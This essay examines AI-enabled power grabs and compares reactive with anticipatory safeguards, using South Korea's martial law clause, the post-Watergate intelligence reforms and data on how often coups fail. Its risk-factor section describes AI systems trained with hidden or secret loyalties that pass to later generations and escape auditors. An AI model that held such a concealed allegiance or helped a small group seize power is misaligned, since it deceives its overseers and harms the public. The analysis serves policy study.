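# Reactive and Anticipatory Safeguards Against AI-Enabled Power Grabs

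## AI-enabled power grabs and the two ways institutions can respond

An AI-enabled power grab is an illegitimate seizure or extension of political power by a person or small group, made possible or much easier by artificial intelligence (AI). The main statement of the danger is *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published in April 2025 through Forethought, a research institute focused on AI strategy. They argue that a few people, possibly just one, could use advanced AI to take over a state, even an established democracy, and that protection has to be in place before AI systems become capable enough to help with a coup.

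Legislatures, courts and companies mostly tighten their rules after someone has exposed an abuse, when they can point to a scandal and know which gap to close. The dispute is over whether this approach would work against AI-enabled power grabs, or whether a society could lose the means to respond before it knew what it had to respond to.

The definition is narrower than "concentration of power". In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even against resistance. They call its concentration extreme when AI lets a few actors disempower most people in a way that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. A power grab need not go that far, since it may capture only one government and may not last. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists two other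 routes to extreme concentration: economic forces that make a company or country too rich for others to restrain, and interference with people's ability to understand what is going on. In a December 2025 interview with Qureshi, Hadshar drew attention to gradual dynamics that a focus on deliberate grabs can hide.

### Four forms of seizure

In a military coup, officers use force or the threat of it to replace the government. Chile's armed forces did this on 11 September 1973, when they overthrew President Salvador Allende and ended 46 years of democratic rule. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the case as a historical analogy for a sudden takeover by AI. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups by military or other elites between 1950 and 2010. Such coups were rare in mature democracies.

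In a self-coup, the incumbent (the person or party that already holds executive office) overrides the limits on that office. South Korea's president tried this in December 2024 and failed within a night.

An elected leader can also seize power slowly, by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changing the law one piece at a time. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says self-coups usually happen this way and gives Venezuela as the best complete example. It was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century and was widely regarded as authoritarian by 2020. His more recent example is Hungary. An abrupt self-coup is unmistakable but leaves opponents very little time to respond. Gradual removal of checks gives them years, though there may be no single day when everyone agrees that a line has been crossed.

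Seizure of power by a company's leaders has the least historical precedent. Davidson finds little beyond the "banana republics", where an American fruit company arranged a coup in a poor country to suit its business. As far as he knows, arms manufacturers have never turned their weapons on the state that buys them. He attributes this to two obstacles. The weapons need soldiers, whom the military trains and who are committed to the rule of law, and a country buys from several manufacturers, who would all have to collude. AI could weaken both obstacles if the weapons operate themselves and one company's systems design most of them.

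### Why rulers have needed other people

Coups depend on what soldiers believe about other soldiers. Davidson takes this point from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that plotters succeed by creating a shared belief that they have already won. Soldiers don't want to fight their colleagues or end up on the losing side, so plotters capture radio stations, or a general may gather the top commanders, announce that they all support the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects. On this account, a tenth of an army can be enough if the rest stand aside. But in a mature democracy the announcement fails, because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their comrades to be loyal to it too.

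Holding power takes cooperation as well. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed power to a more democratic one because discontent was so widespread that the country did not function. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), dictators have needed a coalition of supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings. Ordinary people had some leverage too, since rulers wanted their labour, taxes and military service. Even secret projects needed many people; the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak.

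Replacing human officials with AI also removes people who might refuse an illegal order or tell a reporter about it. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, point out that the people who carry out an American president's orders have legal protection if they refuse to break the law, may face prosecution under a later president if they do break it, and bring moral commitments of their own. Disclosures by insiders also help institutions learn. The My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers and the abuses at Abu Ghraib became public because someone inside spoke up, and reforms followed.

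Needing soldiers and clerks makes it harder to seize power and limits what a ruler can do afterwards, but it doesn't always prevent a seizure. Plenty of dictators have found all the people they needed. The case for alarm depends on AI making a seizure much easier.

### Three risk factors

Forethought identifies three ways in which it might. Loyalty, in what follows, describes behaviour: whose instructions a system carries out when instructions conflict.

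AI systems have singular loyalty when their developers build them to obey one leader or small group ahead of the law. This could happen without anyone plotting it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military under pressure from a rival buys AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists, as commander-in-chief, that the robots obey presidential orders. Engineers train them to follow both the law and the president without settling which takes priority. The robots will then carry out at least some illegal orders, possibly including orders for a coup. Davidson told AXRP that he could not be confident that the letter of existing American law forbids such an arrangement, although he thinks it would violate the intent of the constitution.

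A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve someone other than those it appears to serve. Forethought considers the head of an AI company most likely to create one. Suppose this executive has replaced most of the research staff with obedient AI systems and tells them to give the next generation a hidden allegiance, with no human colleague there to notice. Each generation could then pass the allegiance to the next until an army or a ministry deploys one of these systems. Auditors might detect the allegiance, but they would probably have weaker AI than the company and might lack access to its training data. By 2025, researchers had shown that they could train a model to conceal its aims, though Forethought judged this deception basic and easy to discover.

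Exclusive access means a few people control much stronger systems than anyone else, especially in weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence. Rising costs could reduce the number of leading developers. Within each one, executives or senior officials could reserve the best systems for themselves, citing security. They might then hack an army's autonomous weapons, build new ones in secret, or plan better than their political opponents.

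The three dangers reinforce each other. Exclusive access to systems that do AI research makes a secret loyalty easier to plant and harder for outsiders to find. A secret loyalty can in turn secure exclusive access, because the systems help their hidden master fully and everyone else less well. Davidson thinks singular loyalty in a heavily automated military could be enough by itself for a power grab, even without brilliant strategy. He is much less sure about exclusive access alone, because its most obvious use would be to obtain loyal systems.

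One objection is that AI cannot be loyal in the human sense. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI would make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because software agents can be hacked, may act against the regime, and can only simulate the devotion that strong states draw on. This gives a would-be dictator good reason to hesitate, but it does less to protect everyone else, because the systems would only have to obey for as long as the seizure took. Forethought replies that a coup using unreliable AI might well succeed for a time, and that the old institutions would already have fallen by the time the systems slipped out of the new ruler's control.

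### Where AI stands in late 2026

As of December 2026, the strongest models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. More than a billion people use AI. At the leading companies, it writes most of the code and does a growing share of the research, a condition on which Forethought's secret loyalties scenario depends. Government lags behind private firms in adopting AI. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that AI had yet to transform the work of the US executive branch, and they expected the lag to continue across public agencies. The fully automated army described in the scenarios does not exist.

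*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how today's models respond to people who want power. It put requests for help to 24 models, half from American and half from Chinese developers, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. When users wanted to take power from someone else, the models refused 23.6% of the time on average. The rate was 13.8% when the loser would be an individual and 41.3% when it would be a whole society. These requests were single messages that named no method, and many concerned workplaces, markets or personal relations, so agreeing to help is very different from assisting a coup. Across all types of request, average refusal rates ranged from 1.3% for the most compliant model to 35.2% for the least compliant, and a person with bad intentions can choose which model to use.

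Developers can try to train AI systems to refuse some orders, as a reluctant human subordinate might. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, directs Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even at Anthropic's request, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. Yet Anthropic told *TIME* that the models it supplies to the US military would not necessarily be trained on the same text, which *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) treats as an extraordinary admission. If they are not, the safeguard is weakest in military use, where the comparison to a soldier applies most directly.

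### Reactive and anticipatory adaptation

Institutions can change their rules reactively, after an abuse has occurred and become known, or in anticipation, before the abuse they want to prevent occurs. Either kind of change may produce a safeguard, which is a legal, organisational or technical measure that makes a power grab harder to carry out, or easier to detect or reverse.

Some rules are not purely reactive or purely anticipatory. South Korea's constitution allows a president to proclaim martial law in war or a comparable emergency, and Article 77(5) requires the president to lift it if a majority of all members of the National Assembly request it, according to Umeda (2024) in *FALQs*, written for the Law Library of Congress. A similar clause in an ordinary statute had little effect in the early 1950s. In July 1952 police rounded up legislators and kept scores of them at the Assembly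 overnight so that President Syngman Rhee would have a quorum for his constitutional amendments, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. In 1955 the Supreme Court held that martial law continued until the president chose to end it, whatever the Assembly demanded. The clause was added to the constitution in December 1962, according to Asia Business Daily's *Supreme Court*, an article on that ruling.

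That was nineteen months after Major General Park Chung-hee took power in a coup. The clause did not restrain him. As president, Park declared martial law in 1964 against student protests and in 1972 to bring in a constitution that gave him dictatorial powers (The Korea Times, 2025). The present constitution dates from 1987, after a mass uprising for democracy. It contains the same clause and created a Constitutional Court that can remove an impeached president.

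On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. Hundreds of troops went to the Assembly, police blocked the entrance, and some lawmakers climbed the walls to get in. The Constitutional Court later found that Yoon had ordered military officials to remove members from the chamber before they could vote (The Korea Times, 2025). Of the 300 members, 190 reached the chamber, 39 more than needed, and all voted to end martial law. Yoon complied. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December, and the court unanimously removed him in April 2025.

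Article 77(5) was a reactive safeguard, because by 1987 its drafters had seen decades of rulers using martial law to crush opposition. It did, however, precede the specific abuse that Yoon attempted. *How S. Korea democracy prevailed over reckless leader* (Choe, 2025) quotes the journalist Cho Gab-je, who called Yoon the first president to send armed troops into parliament. The clause's success in 2024 is evidence that a rule written in response to one abuse can stop a later one that takes the same route.

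That comfort may not extend to AI. The clause worked because 190 lawmakers were able to reach the chamber and because the soldiers, as Choe describes, hesitated in front of citizens who blocked them with bare hands. In 1952 the police had obeyed their orders. *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*, published by I-CONnect, says the Assembly's vote would have been impossible in the authoritarian era, although the clause was already in the constitution for much of it. The difference was largely in the people a president had to command, and AI systems loyal to one person would replace those people.

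The aftermath is less encouraging for reactive safeguards. Seventeen months after the failed self-coup, South Korea still had not changed the martial law clause in its constitution, even though its courts, press and legislature were intact. A cross-party proposal would have made martial law lapse unless the Assembly approved it within 48 hours, according to Asia Business Daily. It reached the floor in May 2026, in the Assembly's first vote on a constitutional amendment in 39 years, but Yoon's former party called the bill politically motivated and blocked it with a boycott (The Korea Times, 2026).

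### The case for acting first

The argument that safeguards against AI-enabled power grabs must be anticipatory has five premises. Each can fail separately.

1. AI could let a small group seize a state. The three risk factors carry this premise, since together they would supply the force, administration and planning that once took thousands of willing people. The strongest doubt is that rival companies, other branches of government and the public may have AI nearly as good, in which case power could stay distributed by default, as 80,000 Hours allows.

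2. Success could leave no institution able to respond. A ruler with automated soldiers and officials could ignore a court order, close the legislature and sit out a general strike, and might keep control for a very long time. Against this, a group that captures one government has not captured foreign states or rival firms, and may not fully control its own machines.

3. Nobody can count on failed attempts coming first. If they did come first, institutions would get a warning shot, a failed or partial event that reveals the danger while they can still act, and reactive adaptation might be enough. Secret loyalties and hidden weapons programmes offer little to see before the moment of use, and Forethought suspects that many leaders would consider a seizure only once they had a clear opportunity. But ambitious people often move too early and with poor tools, as Yoon did, so clumsy attempts may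 well precede competent ones.

4. People can design useful safeguards before they fully understand the threat. Some candidates apply old principles to new equipment, such as the rule that no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. O'Keefe and colleagues likewise want the legal framework for AI in the executive branch built before agencies deploy it at scale. The difficulty is that much of what a plotter would ask an AI system to do, from lobbying to searching for software flaws, looks like lawful work, and Forethought admits to significant uncertainty about which rules would be most effective.

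5. The cost of these safeguards, including the risk that someone abuses them, is acceptable. Forethought expects that badly designed rules would slow useful work, and that a determined leader could strip many of them away, but it thinks that even marginal improvements would reduce the danger. The gravest doubt concerns who would hold the new powers, because government oversight that makes a seizure by company leaders harder could make one by government officials easier.

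## What Congress changed after Watergate and the Church Committee, and what lasted

In the 1970s the United States Congress rewrote the rules for presidents and intelligence agencies after a series of scandals. This is the best-known case of reactive adaptation to abuses of executive power, but a senator had proposed one of its central reforms more than twenty years earlier, when there was no scandal to build support for it.

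### Mansfield's committee

In July 1953 Mike Mansfield, a new Democratic senator from Montana, proposed a joint congressional committee to oversee the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). He had supported the agency as a member of the House, voting for the 1947 law that created it and the 1949 law that exempted it from disclosing its budget, staff and operations. He still thought the CIA needed secrecy, but he worried that secrecy would invite abuse if nobody could question it.

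At the time, two temporary Senate subcommittees oversaw the CIA but had no real authority over it, according to the Senate Historical Office's *The Senate Creates the Select Committee on Intelligence* (2026). They rarely met, and when they did, usually only the chair and the CIA director attended, and nobody kept a record.

Leverett Saltonstall, the Republican who chaired the Armed Services Committee, let Mansfield's bill die in 1953 and again in 1954. He had helped set up the existing arrangement, which gave him considerable power over the CIA, and he feared leaks. Mansfield had also broken with custom, since new senators were supposed to keep quiet and all senators were supposed to get the chair's approval before introducing an important bill.

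In 1955 Mansfield tried again, with 35 cosponsors from both parties, and had the bill sent to a committee on which he sat. A commission on government organisation had recommended a permanent body to oversee intelligence, the Rules Committee reported the bill favourably, and the Republican caucus supported it even after President Eisenhower opposed it. But the senior senators united against it. Carl Hayden, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, wrote that Congress had been told what it needed to know and could find out the rest by existing means. The Senate defeated the bill by 59 votes to 27 in April 1956, with ten of Mansfield's cosponsors voting against it, and he failed again in 1958.

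Mansfield could not point to an abuse because the secrecy he wanted to reduce was hiding several that were already under way. This made Hayden's assurance hard to disprove. Anyone who proposes safeguards in advance against people who work in secret faces the same problem. The lack of a scandal was only one of Mansfield's obstacles. By 1976, when the Senate finally created an intelligence committee, he was majority leader, the Vietnam War had damaged trust in government, and younger senators were less willing to defer to committee chairs.

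### Thirty years of hidden abuses

The longest-running programme began in 1945, when the main American telegraph companies started giving the government copies of international telegrams. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, later took over the arrangement, known as SHAMROCK. According to testimony to the Church Committee, the companies understood that the government would use only the messages of foreign intelligence targets. Two of them still gave the NSA most of their international traffic and let it choose what to use. Another sorted its own traffic and passed on copies of selected targets' messages, plus everything sent to one country. The NSA also kept a watch list that included thousands of Americans, among them Frank Church, Howard Baker and Walter Mondale, three senators who later investigated the agency.

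The CIA and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) opened and photographed more than 215,000 letters between the 1950s and 1973. In 1956 the FBI began COINTELPRO, a set of covert operations to disrupt and discredit people the bureau considered a threat to the social order. Its targets included Martin Luther King Jr., opponents of the Vietnam War, and elected officials.

These programmes came to light piecemeal. In January 1970 Christopher Pyle, a former army intelligence officer, published an account of the army's surveillance of civilians. A Senate inquiry then found that army agents had infiltrated civil rights groups, posed as anti-war protesters and spied on members of Congress. The army quietly ended the programme. In 1971 burglars exposed COINTELPRO by stealing files from an FBI office in Pennsylvania and sending them to newspapers.

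In June 1972 police arrested seven men after a break-in at the Watergate complex in Washington. Several were former CIA employees working for President Richard Nixon's re-election campaign. A Senate committee concluded that the administration had, among other things, used the CIA to block an FBI inquiry, and Nixon resigned in August 1974. That December the reporter Seymour Hersh revealed in *The New York Times* that the CIA had been spying on anti-war activists inside the United States, which its charter forbade.

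Thirty years passed between the first SHAMROCK telegrams and the programme's exposure in 1975, and Congress took another three to pass a law on such surveillance. COINTELPRO ran for fifteen years before the burglary that exposed it. The main response, a set of guidelines from the attorney general, came five years later, and Congress never gave the FBI the statutory charter that reformers wanted. The reforms did little for the people whom the agencies had harassed, but the institutions responsible for making reforms had survived.

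### The investigation

In January 1975 the Senate voted 82 to 4 for an inquiry under Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho. The Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities* lists 126 full committee meetings and 40 subcommittee hearings, though sources count the hearings differently. Over 16 months, with a staff of up to 150, the Church Committee interviewed some 800 witnesses in public and closed sessions and reviewed 110,000 documents.

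President Gerald Ford promised that the White House would cooperate. But Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi (2015), in *Fortieth Anniversary*, a study of documents from that spring, found that the CIA designed its arrangements with the committee to keep investigators away from the most important records. White House officials also met to discuss what the agency should tell senators. The committee's staff still obtained material that no outsider had seen, including the "Family Jewels", the CIA's internal report on its misdeeds. When Church opened public hearings on the NSA, he remarked that most Americans did not know the agency's name, according to the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities*.

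The final report, published in April 1976, traced the abuses back to Franklin Roosevelt's administration and did not blame any one party or president. It concluded that agencies had violated citizens' rights mainly because nobody had applied the checks already in the Constitution, and it made 96 recommendations. Critics thought Church was using the inquiry to run for president, and he declared his candidacy in March 1976. Others said the inquiry endangered intelligence officers, especially after gunmen killed the CIA's station chief in Athens in December 1975.

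Even then, Mansfield's committee nearly failed again. John Stennis, who had chaired Armed Services since 1969, did not want to lose control of intelligence. Barry Goldwater, who had sat on the Church Committee, wrote to him that the less senators knew about the CIA, the better off the country was. The Rules Committee called the plan for an oversight committee an overreaction and voted 5 to 4 to replace it with another temporary committee. Mansfield, now majority leader, had a small group negotiate a compromise, which the Senate approved on 19 May 1976. The Senate Historical Office's history suggests that a determined leader and fifteen months of hearings were barely enough to overcome the chairs who had stopped him in 1956.

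### What the reforms did

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had 15 members, eight of them drawn from the Appropriations, Armed Services, Foreign Relations and Judiciary committees. It controlled the CIA's budget and legislation but shared oversight of military intelligence and the FBI with other committees. Senators could serve on it for only eight years, so that they would not become apologists for the agencies. The House created a similar committee in 1977.

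In 1972, before Congress acted, the Supreme Court ruled that the government needed a warrant for electronic surveillance in domestic security cases. That precedent mattered more once details of domestic spying emerged, according to Boise State University's *Curtailment of the National Security State* (2019). The ruling left open what the government could do when spying on foreign powers and their agents. Congress addressed that gap with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which passed the Senate 95 to 1 and the House 246 to 128. FISA created a special court of federal judges who meet in secret. Officials, who had once decided for themselves whom to wiretap, now had to show this court probable cause to believe that a proposed target was a foreign power or its agent.

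Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 after Nixon refused to spend large sums it had appropriated, including half the funds for a clean water programme it had passed over his veto. Under the Act, a president who wants to cancel spending must ask Congress, and may withhold the money for 45 days of session while it decides. If Congress does not agree, the president must release the money. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, can sue if the president refuses.

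Congress also put watchdogs inside the executive branch. The Inspector General Act of 1978 placed inspectors general in a dozen departments and agencies to look for fraud, waste and misconduct. The president appoints them with the Senate's consent and can remove them, but has to tell Congress why. Another 1978 law created a special counsel to protect federal whistleblowers and a board to hear civil servants' appeals. The president could remove the special counsel and board members only for causes such as neglect of duty. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 limited presidential emergency powers.

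Some changes came by executive order instead. Ford used one to ban political assassination, and Church objected that any later president could lift the ban with another. President Carter's broader order on intelligence lasted only until 1981.

### Surveillance law after 2001

FISA survived, though presidents did not always obey it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept some Americans' international communications without the FISA court's approval. *The New York Times* exposed the programme in 2005, and Congress allowed much of this kind of surveillance in 2008, under looser judicial supervision. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed that the agency was also collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress ended this in 2015.

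Congress had created committees to notice secret surveillance, but Welna (2015), in *Latest Domestic Surveillance Issues Conjure Up Church Committee's Probe*, reported that much of the recent public information about it had come from Snowden and not from Congress. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy institute, told Welna that she could not say whether abuses like those of the 1970s were happening again, because nobody had investigated thoroughly enough to find them. Some members of Congress knew about the programmes but had learned of them in secret briefings and could not discuss them openly. In 2004, the Senate had dropped the eight-year limit on membership of its intelligence committee.

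Reactive adaptation has a mixed record here. Decades after the original reforms, Congress could still change the law in response to an exposure, but it still depended on leaks. One of its two responses also legalized much of what the executive had been doing without permission.

### The dismissal of the inspectors general

The protections for inspectors general were never strong. Ronald Reagan dismissed all of them when he took office in 1981, then reappointed some after Congress protested. Congress later required 30 days' notice of any removal. After President Donald Trump removed several inspectors general in 2020, Congress amended the law again in 2022 to require the president to give a substantive reason specific to each case.

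On 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, covering all but two of the cabinet departments that had one, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. Each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities". He gave Congress no advance notice. The White House called the dismissed officials "rogue, partisan bureaucrats", according to Government Executive (2025).

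Eight of the fired inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes began her ruling with the aftermath of Nixon's resignation, according to Law & Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law*. She found that Trump had violated the Inspector General Act, but she would not order the government to reinstate them. *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) explained her reasoning that losing 30 days in office was not irreparable harm. If she reinstated them, Trump could give the required notice and lawfully remove them a month later.

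The ruling exposes a weakness in the safeguard's design. Notice gives Congress a month to object, hold hearings or threaten to block a successor, but it accomplishes little if most members do not want to act. The senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote to Trump to ask for his reasons. But by May he had nominated replacements at four of the eight plaintiffs' agencies, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, and in June two of the nominations advanced. The nominee for the Department of Labor was Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman. Filling the posts formally restores the offices, but inspectors general who have seen 17 others fired by email have reason to be careful.

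The government defended itself on constitutional grounds. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin*, Soskin (2025), a former inspector general of the Department of Transportation, supported the government, arguing that presidents may remove executive officials at will and that the narrow exceptions do not cover inspectors general. Reyes put off ruling on the inspectors' remaining claims until the Supreme Court had decided a case about other officials.

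### Money that presidents do not spend

The Impoundment Control Act has come under similar pressure from Trump and his budget director, Russell Vought, who contend that it is unconstitutional. They argue that an appropriation sets a ceiling on spending, and that presidents had declined to spend money since Thomas Jefferson's time without Congress treating it as a usurpation. Opponents argue that a president who can refuse to spend has a veto that Congress cannot override, which the Constitution does not grant.

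In 2025 Congress's audit office found that the administration had broken the Impoundment Control Act several times. In late August the White House asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid. Under the Act it could hold the money for 45 days of session, but the authority to spend it would expire on 30 September, the end of the government's financial year. The cancellation could therefore take effect without Congress's agreement. Aid groups sued, and on 26 September the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion while the case continued. The Court said the government had made a strong enough showing, at that early stage, that the Act barred private groups from bringing such a suit.

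If that view prevails, enforcement will depend largely on whether the Comptroller General is willing to sue. Congress wrote the 1974 law with Nixon's open refusals in mind and did not block requests timed so that the deadline would pass. A president used such a request fifty years later.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The most far-reaching setback for independent officials came on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court voted six to three to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC, founded in 1914, polices competition and consumer protection. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the law allowed the president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The 1935 decision held that Franklin Roosevelt could not remove a commissioner on other grounds. The new case arose after Trump dismissed two Democratic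 commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025 because their service did not fit his priorities.

Chief Justice John Roberts's argument in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) starts from the Constitution's text, which gives "the executive Power" to a single president and makes that president responsible for faithfully executing the laws. No president can do this alone, so other officers act on the president's behalf. If the president cannot dismiss them, voters will hold the president responsible for people the president does not control. The first Congress accepted this reasoning in 1789, when it recognised the president's power to remove the heads of the new departments. James Madison described a chain in which officials depend on the president and the president depends on the community.

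*Humphrey's Executor* had made an exception on the ground that the FTC exercised no executive power. Roberts rejected that claim because the agency enforces some 80 statutes and collects billions of dollars in penalties. Slaughter's lawyers proposed letting Congress restrict removals where reasonable. Roberts replied that this would let Congress take most of the Justice Department out of the president's control.

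The argument also bears on tyranny. At the Constitutional Convention, Edmund Randolph called a single executive "the foetus of monarchy." Other delegates answered that it was the best protection against monarchy, and Alexander Hamilton later argued that when several people share executive power, the public cannot tell whom to blame. Independent officials can abuse their power too, and voters cannot dismiss them. The Regulatory Review's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion* (2026) found the decision's consequences mixed and potentially troubling, but welcomed the president's ability to oversee independent agencies' regulations as he does those of other agencies.

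Madison's chain holds only as long as the president depends on the community. An incumbent who plans a self-coup intends to end that dependence, and officials whom the president can dismiss at will are poorly placed to stop it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, called the decision "egregiously wrong" and argued that text, history, precedent and 140 years of practice allowed Congress to protect the commissioners. *A President Unbound*, a critical essay in the *California Law Review*, adds that the Court had overwhelmingly rejected the "unitary executive" theory in *Morrison v. Olson*, the 1988 case in which it upheld the independence of prosecutors whom Congress had provided for after Watergate.

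The ruling probably ends similar protections at other commissions that sue in federal court, issue binding rules and decide cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. In an earlier case about two other boards, including the civil servants' appeals board created in 1978, a dissenting judge estimated that about 33 agencies would lose their independence under the majority's reasoning, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit* reported. Trump had already dismissed the special counsel, Hampton Dellinger. A judge ruled in March 2025 that the dismissal was illegal, Fortune (2025) reported, but an appeals court let it take effect within days and Dellinger dropped the case.

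Congress gave these agencies their powers on the assumption that they would be partly independent of the White House, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) says of several of them. The agencies still have those powers, although the assumption no longer holds. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, asked whether Congress would have delegated so much authority if it had foreseen the ruling.

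In *Trump v. Cook*, however, decided 5–4 on the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, keep her post while her case continued. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains that the Court treated the Federal Reserve as a successor to the early national banks, which had operated independently of the president. The Court also required the government to explain its evidence against Cook and give her a chance to respond. *Slaughter* did not settle whether Congress may protect lower-ranking officers or ordinary civil servants.

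The reforms outside the executive branch have lasted better than those inside it. The intelligence committees and the FISA court, which belong to Congress and the judiciary, still operate. The inspectors general and the special counsel worked inside the executive branch, where a president had the motive to remove them and, increasingly, the legal authority. This is a risk for AI safeguards that rely on an independent regulator, because if the regulator enforces the law, the president may now be able to dismiss its leaders even if a statute restricts their removal.

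### What the reforms depended on

Exposure depended on insiders who disclosed what they knew and newspapers that could publish it. Pyle had worked in army intelligence, and Hersh had sources who knew about the CIA's domestic operations. Exposure also depended on luck, because the Watergate burglars were caught in the act and the FBI burglars were not. A secret programme with fewer people, or none who objected, might have lasted longer than SHAMROCK did.

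Congress then needed powers that the president could not take away. It could issue subpoenas, pay its own investigators and decide what to publish. The Church Committee made details of SHAMROCK public over the Ford administration's objections. It also helped that Democrats controlled both houses under two Republican presidents, and that Ford had not been elected to national office. Even so, the 82 votes for the inquiry included many Republicans. By contrast, when Trump dismissed the inspectors general in 2025, his party controlled both houses.

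The reforms depended on officials who were willing to talk or to refuse orders. In October 1973 Nixon's attorney general and deputy attorney general both left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate, and the public reaction forced Nixon to accept a new one. Two years later William Colby, the CIA's director, testified to Congress although Ford's advisers had wanted to restrict what he said, and he later supported a permanent oversight committee. Nixon would not have met such refusals from AI systems that carried out their instructions without objection.

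Presidents also had to obey the courts. In July 1974 the Supreme Court unanimously ordered Nixon to hand over recordings of his conversations. He complied, and one recording showed that he had joined the cover-up. He resigned sixteen days after the ruling. The Court could not seize the tapes itself, and its order worked because Nixon and those around him thought they could not defy it.

None of these conditions is specific to the technology of the 1970s, and each can weaken without AI. Reactive adaptation can also fail while some of them still hold. In the inspectors general case, the press reported the dismissals at once and a court found them unlawful, but the officials did not get their jobs back, and the government did not have to defy any order to keep them out.

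### Church's warning

Frank Church doubted that exposure and reform would always be possible. He discussed the investigation on NBCUniversal's *Meet the Press. August 17, 1975* (1975), a month before his committee's public hearings began. Without naming the NSA, he said that the government had developed the ability to monitor messages sent through the air. The country needed this ability to watch its enemies abroad, he said, but the government could turn it on Americans at any time, and then nobody would have any privacy left.

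He then imagined a dictator taking charge of the United States. The technology could make tyranny total, he said, and "there would be no way to fight back", because the government could learn of any attempt to organise resistance, however private. He wanted every agency with this technology to work within the law and under proper supervision, so that the country never crossed "the abyss from which there is no return".

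Church made this anticipatory argument on national television, although the inquiry he led was reactive. The investigation had shown him what the agencies could do and that they had already misused their capabilities. He also wanted supervision because a future government might use those capabilities to leave no committee like his able to investigate. The law that Congress passed three years later restricted how agencies could use their surveillance technology but let them keep it.

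## Whether failed power grabs give warning in time

Waiting for evidence before writing rules works only if the evidence arrives while a government can still use it. For power grabs, that evidence would most likely be a failed attempt. Those who favor writing rules before such evidence appears assume that nobody can count on a failed attempt coming before a successful one.

A failed power grab is a useful warning only under four conditions. It has to leave the courts, legislature and press in working order. People with authority have to recognise it as an attempt to take power, even though it may look like a riot or a technical fault. Its lesson has to apply to the next attempt, which may take a different route. Finally, reform has to pass before the next attempt.

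The chance that the first serious attempt gives a useful warning is *f × r × a × t*, where *f* is the chance that the attempt fails, *r* the chance that people then recognise it, *a* the chance that its lesson applies, and *t* the chance that reform comes in time, each given that the earlier conditions hold. If *f* is 0.5 and each of the others is 0.8, the result is about 0.26. Only the value of *f* has any supporting data, but the example shows that someone fairly optimistic about every step can still expect to get no useful warning most of the time. The calculation excludes other warnings that improve the odds, such as a successful seizure in another country or a plot that police discover before it starts.

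### How often coups fail

Powell and Thyne introduced the standard dataset of coups in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011) and still update it. *Coups and regimes* counts 491 attempts in the dataset, of which 245 succeeded, so almost exactly half failed. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* dates the successes to between 1950 and 2024. A second dataset, the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, covers 1945 to early 2026 and lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts, a failure rate of 46%. It also lists 281 conspiracies. Counting those as failures raises the rate to 59% of known plots, but this excludes an unknown number of plots that were never discovered.

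A country that relies on the first attempt at a power grab failing has roughly even odds of being right, though the odds vary widely between countries. Plotters failed in 4 of 13 attempts in Haiti and in all 13 in Venezuela. Failure often did little to discourage the next group. Bolivia had 23 attempts, 12 of which failed.

These figures are weaker evidence about AI-enabled attempts than they seem. Powell and Thyne count only illegal and open attempts by soldiers or other state elites to remove the sitting executive, and they count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for seven days. This definition excludes self-coups, which the executive carries out, and it would exclude a seizure through secretly loyal AI until it came into the open. Venezuela, for example, lost its democracy to an elected president, though every coup attempt listed for it in the table failed.

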